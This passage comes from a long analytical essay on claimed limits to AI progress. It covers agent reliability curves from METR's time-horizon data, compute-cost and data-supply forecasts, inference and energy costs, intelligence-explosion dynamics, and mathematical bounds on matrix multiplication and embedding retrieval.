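Under the model, high reliability looks far off. As in Sinha and colleagues' calculation, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every seven months, they take about two years to grow tenfold and make up that loss.

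Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is within the margin of error. Under this model, halving the hazard rate doubles both horizons, which explains why they had been growing at the same rate.

People fit the constant-hazard model less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%, so the gap between people and the model is much wider than the paper suggests.

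### The curve with a declining hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how patients survive. It adds a shape, k, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k = 1. It rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.7, the hazard drops by about 19% each time the distance into the task doubles.

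Hamilton (2026) found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameter was no closer to the human one. Hamilton takes this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors.

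Ord changed his mind within two weeks. On 4 February, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. The improved fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better.

The table compares the curves, all set to cross at 50%. The last column uses METR's formula with β = 1.

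| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Weibull, shape 0.37 (people) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 88% | 99.0% |
| 1/8 | 92% | 85% | 73% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5% | 22% | 11% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.8% | 14% | 6% |

If the hazard is constant, the chance of success on a task eight times as long as the horizon halves eight times, to 0.4%. With a shape of 0.7, it halves only about 4.3 times (8 to the power 0.7), to about 5%, which is 13 times as high. The human shape gives 22%, in line with the 12-hour result that had puzzled Ord.

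With the same horizon, a declining hazard makes an agent less reliable on short tasks. An agent with a ten-hour horizon and a shape of 0.7 reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard. A declining hazard therefore helps someone who wants an occasional success on a very long job but hurts someone who needs a short job done right every time.

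Nobody knows which of these curves is right at the extremes. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven language models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

### Steadier agents or a mixture of tasks

A hazard that declines with task length may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of eight hours on the easy half of the tasks and 17 minutes on the hard half. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 92% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds at half the easy ones and practically none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. The pooled results show a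 steeply declining hazard even though the hazard is constant on every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if β is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards produces METR's curve exactly. Hazards that rise during every task can produce it too, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

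Running agents twice on the same task would test whether their hazard, the risk of failing at each moment, is constant or declines during a task. If it is constant, agents should succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as often as they succeed once at a similar two-hour task. If it declines, they should succeed at the two-hour task more often than that, because its second hour is less risky than its first.

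A rough check with GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, suggests the opposite. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed 42% of the time, averaged over all the tasks. METR's curve with β = 1 gives a single run only a 33% chance of success on tasks twice as long.

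Zhao ran this test properly on METR's records. No model's results clearly favoured a declining hazard. In the older data, the results for five leading models counted against a declining hazard, though in the newer data the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings assume that runs are independent, that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. A loose match between human time and difficulty could also produce the pattern. In controlled tests, mostly on older models, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did find that accuracy per step fell during a run.

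So Ord's correction is a reasonable description of success rates across METR's tasks, but there is little evidence that it describes what happens inside a run.

### The cost of a success

If the half-life model holds, a person must be cheaper than an AI agent beyond some task length, however cheap the agent is. Each added half-life halves the chance of success, which doubles the average number of attempts per success, and each attempt also takes longer. The expected cost of a task of n half-lives is therefore proportional to n × 2ⁿ. A task of eight half-lives takes 256 attempts on average, and one of 20 takes about a million.

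The arithmetic is correct for an agent that discovers a failure only at the end of the task and then starts over from scratch. The table is based on a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon and an assumed cost per full attempt of one-twentieth of what a person would charge.

| Method | Work done, in full attempts | Cost relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after each failed attempt, constant hazard | 256 | 12.8 |
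| Start again as soon as something goes wrong, constant hazard | 46 | 2.3 |
| Start again after each failed attempt, Weibull with shape 0.7 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Start again after each failed attempt, METR's curve | 9 | 0.45 |
| Check each eighth of the task and redo it if wrong, constant hazard | 2 | 0.1, plus the checks |

With the Weibull curve, cost per success still eventually grows faster than any power of the length, but much later. With METR's curve and β = 1, the number of attempts per success grows in proportion to the length, so the cost per success grows roughly as the length squared. The data can't distinguish between these two curves, so the argument's claim of exponential growth comes from a choice of formula.

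Checkpoints help with long jobs more than a change in the shape of the success curve does. A coding agent can run tests after each part of a job and return to the last working version if they fail. If each part is one half-life long, the agent succeeds at it half the time and needs two tries on average. The whole job then takes about twice as much work as a single clean run, whether it has eight parts or 800, so the work no longer grows exponentially with length even though the hazard is the same.

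This depends on how many faults the checks catch. If the tests miss one faulty part in ten, about 9% of the parts they accept will be faulty, and the chance that all eight are sound is 47%. That chance is far better than 0.4%, but it still falls exponentially as more parts are added. Some work also has no good point at which to check it. A bad design decision may pass every test for weeks while much of the later work comes to depend on it.

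Retries are less dependable than the half-life model implies, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per task, but it needs an average of 1.1 attempts on the first kind and ten on the second, or 5.6 overall. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those might have achieved nothing, whatever the budget. Retries are also useful only if successes can be recognised. METR's scoring program does this for free, but an employer may have to pay an expert to do it.

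A company can instead give the agent one attempt and hand the failures to a person. Leaving aside the cost of checking, this saves money whenever the agent's chance of success is higher than its price as a fraction of the person's. If the agent costs a twentieth as much as the person, it needs to succeed more than 5% of the time. On a task eight times the agent's horizon, one attempt would lose money under the half-life model, roughly break even under the Weibull curve, and save money under METR's curve.

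The task length above which a person is cheaper than an agent also rises as agents improve. If a task is eight times as long as the current horizon, the horizon has to double only three times before an agent has an even chance of completing it. That takes 21 months at the original rate and about nine at the rate METR measured for models since 2024. Developers may have achieved some of that growth by spending more on each run, in which case using an agent saves less money.

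### Work outside the test set

All of these curves describe success on one set of mostly software tasks, which METR chose partly because a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The people it timed were also new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

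Length and difficulty are hard to separate even within the set. Longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways, so an agent may fail an eight-hour task because of one difficult idea rather than because it had more time to make a mistake. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between two and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A flat stretch like this can also change the shape of a fitted hazard curve without any change in how agents work.

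The shape is uncertain for individual models too. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like shape, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. Hamilton's estimate for it was close to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who thought it might be noise. A shape fitted to models from 2025 and earlier is weak evidence about later ones.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. He extends the chart to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal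 figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's index and is well beyond what METR's tasks could measure in the spring, so the largest ratios partly reflect a weak forecast. But the gap between tidy tests and office work is probably real. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

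The two OpenAI figures are also hard to reconcile with a half-life. If agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, a constant hazard would give about 3.5% on three-hour tasks, far below the 46% reported. The figures may not cover the same model or month, but a gap this large suggests that something other than length, such as vague instructions or missing background, causes many of the failures on short tasks. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam takes up. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent that did all the others perfectly would only just reach 80%, and its 80% horizon would be almost no guide to how long it could work without making a mistake.

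## Forecasts that further progress would cost too much

An agent that is too expensive for a job this year may be cheap enough next year. Some researchers argue more broadly that AI progress will become unaffordable because each improvement takes many times as much computation as the last.

### The projected price of fewer errors

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). The researchers searched 1,058 papers on tasks such as labelling photographs and translating sentences, and recorded each system's error rate and how much computation it used. They fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes.

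The compute used on ImageNet, the photograph collection, grew as about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The margin of error ran from the seventh power to nearly the 14th, which puts the increase in compute needed to halve the error between about 130 and 15,000 times. This fit measured compute as the number of operations in a single pass through the network. A cruder measure, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the training time, gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet and around 50 for finding objects in pictures.

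Thompson and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect at least the fourth power. Halving a statistical error usually takes at least four times as many examples. If a network needs more parameters than it has examples, it must also become four times as large. Training cost is roughly size times examples, so it rises 16-fold. (Language models don't fit this account well, since Chinchilla had about 20 training tokens for each parameter.)

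Extending the power laws gave these prices for a single training run on the hardware of the time:

| Test | Best error rate in 2020 | Target | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $10²⁰ |
| MS COCO (finding objects) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions about a text) | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million |
| CoNLL 2003 (recognising names) | 6.5% | 2% | $10³⁵ |

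Reaching the 5% target on ImageNet would also emit about ten billion pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as New York City emits in a month. An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well but implied a cost of $10¹⁹, a hundred million times the power-law estimate.

Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets if current trends continued, and that researchers would have to make it far more efficient or replace it.

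### The forecast two years later

Thompson and colleagues updated the paper in 2022, when the best error rate on ImageNet was 9%. Under the 2020 power law, reducing the error from 11.5% to 9% should have taken about 30 times the compute and cost around $30 million. They instead estimated the cost of reaching 9% at about $1 million, the same as their 2020 estimate for 11.5%. On MS COCO, the error had fallen to 38.7%. The old law implied that this would cost several billion dollars, but their new estimate was $100,000.

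Thompson and colleagues rounded these figures to the nearest power of ten and used newer prices, so the comparison is rough. But rounding and newer prices can't explain an error of more than 10,000 times on MS COCO. A more likely reason is that few papers reported their compute. Even in 2022, the fits for the tests other than ImageNet used only 12 to 20 systems each.

The estimated costs of the remaining targets also changed. The estimate for a 5% error on ImageNet fell from $100 billion to $1 billion, and the estimate for a 30% error on MS COCO fell from $10¹⁵ to $1 million. The estimate for the 2% target on SQuAD rose, apparently because the update gave no credit for partly correct answers.

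Some of the targets may be unreachable however much is spent. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, so a classifier that identified every image correctly would still miss the 5% error target. The fitted lines assume no minimum error rate, so they give a cost even for error rates that a system could reach only by matching some of the wrong labels.

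Thompson and colleagues were right that spending would rise steeply. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for less than a week, while a leading system in 2019 used about a thousand specialised chips for six days. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The ImageNet trend also looked steeper in the 2022 data, where each halving of the error took more than 5,000 times as much compute.

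But the dollar projections held both hardware and methods fixed. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of improvements in methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better methods alone would close the 100,000-fold gap to the 5% target in 15 years. If computation per dollar also doubled every two and a half years, it would take 11 years. If spending also grew 2.4-fold a year, it would take six. Thompson and colleagues doubted that better methods helped the leading systems as much as the others, and suspected that finding such methods also takes more compute.

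The projections also do not include a budget. Companies have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single language models, so $1 billion is no longer an absurd price for a training run, but they have little reason to spend that much to raise ImageNet accuracy by four percentage points.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Gwern also objects to the emissions figures. He argues that the most efficient small networks come from research on very large ones, and that a trained network may replace something that pollutes more. A commenter replies that Gwern wrongly accuses Thompson of ignoring earlier scaling studies, several of which appear in the paper's comparison. Gwern's point about small networks matters more for the forecast, because an expensive experiment can make later systems cheaper.

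### How quickly methods improve

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. Patel and Han's experiments with yearly recipes, described earlier, imply a halving time of about 13 months.

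These rates may not apply to every size of model. The estimate by Ho's team implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain this way. Other published innovations added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

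An advantage can grow with scale. Suppose the old method needs C^1.2 operations to match what the new one does with C. The new method saves a factor of 10 when C is 10⁵ and a factor of 1,000 when C is 10¹⁵, so someone who trains only small models would see much less of the improvement.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on Gundlach's work, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer itself. Its author disclaims expertise, but the figure is compatible with Gundlach's experiments. Better training text has brought further gains. If much of the measured progress depends on scale, a freeze on spending would slow efficiency gains too, as Thompson and colleagues suspected.

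Prices for users have fallen even faster. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed test score had fallen between nine- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Broader price data suggest a five- to tenfold fall a year for leading models, or about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

Achieving the best performance can become more expensive even as the price of matching last year's performance falls. Thompson's forecast was about the cost of the best performance, but someone who wants to automate a particular job can wait for existing performance to get cheaper.

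### The supply of text

A shortage of text could limit language models even if money didn't. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that language models would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032.

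The middle of that range follows from figures already given. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,350 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that level in the middle of 2028. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run, so the date would be earlier.

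The main change between the two forecasts was in what counts as usable. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and edited articles, and that a model can read the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of rereading in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs. If a model reads a text once and then R more times, their formula gives the reading a value of

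1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

times that of a single reading.

| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text, but after about 40 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for some repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so multiplying that figure by 16 would count part of the benefit twice.

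Developers can also have models write new training text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model learned mostly from the previous one's output, rare material disappeared first and the text eventually became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested a more realistic case, in which developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced each time, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original value if the old data are kept.

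Training on synthetic text can also improve a model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, compared ways of teaching a model facts from the same text. A model trained ten times on the original answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered about 29%. The rewriting added no facts, so it makes the existing supply of text go further but does not replace it. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results, a model can also produce solutions that nobody has written before.

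Caputo (2025) reported in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that leading models were using about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock, yet companies were apparently already having trouble. Good text on a particular subject can run short long before the total stock does. By the time the paper appeared, Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic.

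The date forecast in 2022 has passed, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses fell faster in 2026 than before. The 2024 forecast can't be judged yet. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, which at 20 tokens per parameter means at most about 18 trillion tokens. Anthropic probably used a different ratio, but the stock of text is not yet a hard limit at this scale.

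### What agents cost to run

A company pays once to train a model, but pays for computation every time someone uses it. Ord thinks much of the recent progress has come from spending more on each use. In October 2025 he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model he presumed it was built from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Six of those points remained when both models wrote the same amount, and the other 28 came from letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as many tokens. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

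That comparison covers the move to reasoning models, which a company makes only once. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) looks for a continuing trend. Ord started from METR's chart of how agents' time horizons grew with the amount they could spend on each task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, and compared it with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

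Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most economical point and $13 an hour near the limit of its abilities. For o3, the figures were $40 and $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, though he warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices were estimates.

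Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published two replies on its blog. One points out that longer jobs also cost more when people do them. If an agent's cost stays at the same fraction of a person's, progress can continue to longer jobs without making agents uncompetitive.

The other reply calculates that fraction from METR's records. Successful runs near a leading model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that fraction hadn't risen as horizons grew. With spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit.

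Ord's figures are so much higher because he used the spending limit for each task, and most runs cost far less than that. GPT-5's horizon kept growing at high limits because it succeeded on a few tasks of four hours or more. Ord's method divides the price of those long tasks by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

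Redwood's calculation has the opposite weakness, since successful runs are probably cheaper than average. But even if half of all runs failed and each failure cost ten times as much as a success, one success plus one failure would cost about a third of the human price. Redwood has the better evidence about the trend. Ord's warning still applies to records set with an unlimited budget, though probably not for long. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, even his $350 for o3 would drop to the human rate in six to eight months.

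In July 2026 METR proposed measuring the affordable limit directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people get more improvement for the money than agents do. METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements, or $170,000 if the price stays the same. METR had only preliminary results for agents, so it couldn't yet estimate their expenditure horizon.

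### Chips, money and power

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest constraint, and chip production would allow a run several times larger. Their estimates of what the power supply would allow ranged from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would pay for it.

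Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $230 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres. As of February 2026, they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year.

Spending can't keep growing by about 70% a year for long. Starting from $400 billion in 2025, it would reach nearly $10 trillion in 2031, close to a tenth of today's world output. This is a stronger cost argument than Thompson's because it has a definite bound and a date. But it limits only spending growth, and progress also comes from better methods and cheaper chips.

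Shortages have already appeared. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent monitor named data centres as a main cause. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power and finished buildings. Memory chips also became scarce, and their prices rose several-fold within months. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand to supply larger customers, including AI companies.

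So far, these shortages have raised prices and delayed projects without stopping progress. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold each year after GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a thirtieth of that. Companies have instead put much of their computing capacity into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A forecast based on the size of a single training run leaves out both these costs and the progress they bring.

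### Whether self-improvement gets too expensive

If AI could do AI research, it might find better methods faster than costs rose. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that this would lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research enough to produce a further gain a fifth as large. The total is then 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, or 1.25 times the original gain. If each further gain is only a tenth as large, the total is about 1.11 times the original. The total grows without limit only if each gain produces another at least as large as itself.

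Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each increase in its ability speeds research up by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that it has accelerated, but they agree with Naam that further progress takes increasing amounts of money, with each unit requiring more research spending than the one before.

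The meaning of "each unit of progress" depends on the vertical axis, because the size of a point on a capability scale is partly a matter of convention, as with the Epoch index described earlier. If every 14 points on an index doubles the speed at which AI does research, steady growth in points means exponential growth in research speed. If every 14 points adds only a fixed amount of speed, the same line on the chart implies much weaker feedback. Two METR researchers and seven other economists worked through a series of simple models of self-improvement in 2026, but such models can't give a reliable forecast until someone measures how test scores translate into research output.

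Research spending, on the horizontal axis, is also a flawed measure because it rises when chips, memory or researchers become more expensive, even if a company gets no more of them. Some of the apparent decline in returns may therefore come from rising prices for scarce inputs.

Naam's claim about acceleration has fared worst. Smith cites Epoch AI's finding that progress has been faster since the first reasoning models, as well as a November 2026 METR report on research inside Anthropic. METR found that progress sped up in late 2025 and that this was not caused by faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR used Anthropic's own capability index and unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the report. Even if METR is right, a speed-up caused by AI might not be strong enough to sustain itself.

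The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that both fields let a model practise on problems with checkable answers. The argument is plausible for making a training run faster, as in the speedrun, but less so for choosing which expensive experiment to run. However, Patel (2026) accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

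The time each round takes matters as well as the size of the gain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for one round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose every round doubles an AI's abilities. If the rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, growth is still faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Pretraining alone currently takes weeks or months, so rounds that include a new pretraining run can't get much shorter than that until pretraining gets faster.

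## Telling a sound limit from a misapplied one

Most of the failed arguments contained no arithmetic mistakes. The theorem about single-layer perceptrons is still true, and LeCun's formula is correct for any machine that meets its assumptions. The arguments failed because people applied such results to a machine, task or budget that the results didn't cover. Seven questions catch most mistakes of this kind.

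- Does the argument cover every method, or only one? If only one, another method may get past the limit, as a second layer did for perceptrons.
- Does it concern the worst case, or the cases people want? A method can be hopeless on inputs that nobody will ever give it. The van Rooij proof, for instance, needs a learner that copes with any pattern of behaviour, while the engineer only needs one that copes with human behaviour.
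- Are errors independent and beyond repair? A system that notices and undoes its mistakes can work for much longer than its error rate suggests. Independence matters because repeated attempts help only if they go wrong in different ways.
- Is growth exponential or a power law, and where on the curve is the task now? If the cost doubles with each added unit, a budget ten times as large buys only about three more units. But even exponential growth does no harm if the task people want is still cheap.
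- Is the scarce resource fixed? Thompson's forecast priced future systems with the hardware and methods of 2020, and both improved.
- Does the measure match the capability? Loss on web text includes uncertainty about wording that has nothing to do with getting a sum right.
- Would the argument rule out people as well? People speak one word at a time and make mistakes, yet they write long correct proofs. If the premises are equally true of people, the conclusion is either false or too weak to matter. This check is quick because it doesn't require finding the error.

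### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3. Volker Strassen lowered that bound to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 it was about 2.371. Any method has to write out n² numbers, so ω can't be less than 2. Alman and Li (2026) note that this was the only known lower bound and that people often conjectured that ω was exactly 2.

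There were also proofs that particular methods could go no further. *Matrix Multiplication*, a page in an online list of open problems, cites a 2015 proof by Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall that one standard form of analysis couldn't bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that broad generalisations of it couldn't bring it below about 2.3078. The 2024 record was already slightly below the first figure. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, using a different technique to which neither limit applied. Several mathematicians re-proved the result in other ways, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

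Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam soon proved that the new kind of argument couldn't go below 9/4 either. After the earlier experience, nobody could have known from this alone whether 9/4 was the real limit or just another limit on a technique. OpenAI answered the question on 24 November with a proof that no method has a lower exponent, and it formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument:

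1. Suppose some method had an exponent below 9/4.
2. It could then repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network, made of parts that each read at most three bits, that tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem gives a minimum cost for such networks.
4. Enough rounds of shrinking would take the cost below that minimum, so no such method exists.

The theorem in OpenAI's paper covers every sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that gives the exact product of two matrices, including any that an AI system might invent. The Lean version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent for ordinary numbers. The paper also gives a minimum for every matrix size, which the Lean version doesn't cover. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not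 counting additions. For n = 1,000,000 that is about 16 trillion, or 16 for each number in the answer.

This limit is mild. Doubling n multiplies the minimum work by about 4.8, and just writing out the answer already takes four times as long, so the theorem doesn't make any matrix too large to multiply. At a thousand trillion multiplications a second, roughly the speed of one AI chip, the schoolbook method would multiply those two matrices, each with a million rows, in about 17 minutes. According to Maier, the result won't change practical computing.

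The theorem also doesn't rule out faster methods for easier problems. If most of the entries are zero, a program can skip them. If an approximate product is good enough, it can use a random sample of the rows and columns. Checking a product also takes fewer steps than computing it. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s takes only about n² steps and is very unlikely to miss an error if repeated a few times.

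### One vector per document

The next limit is just as sound but much easier to misapply. Many search systems represent each document by one list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. They turn the query into a vector too and return the documents whose vectors are closest to it in direction. This is fast because they can compute the document vectors in advance.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query returns exactly that set. All vectors have length 1, and every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by a margin of at least 2γ.

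Take two different sets. Some document i is only in the first, and some document j is only in the second. The first query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second must do the reverse, so the two query vectors have to be at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be no more sets than that. Taking logarithms gives

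d ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/γ).

Weller and colleagues consider γ = 0.1 roughly standard in practice. Each added dimension then multiplies the possible number of sets by at most 11. They calculate these minimum dimensions:

| Documents | Every set of 2 | Every set of 10 | Every set of 100 | Every set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

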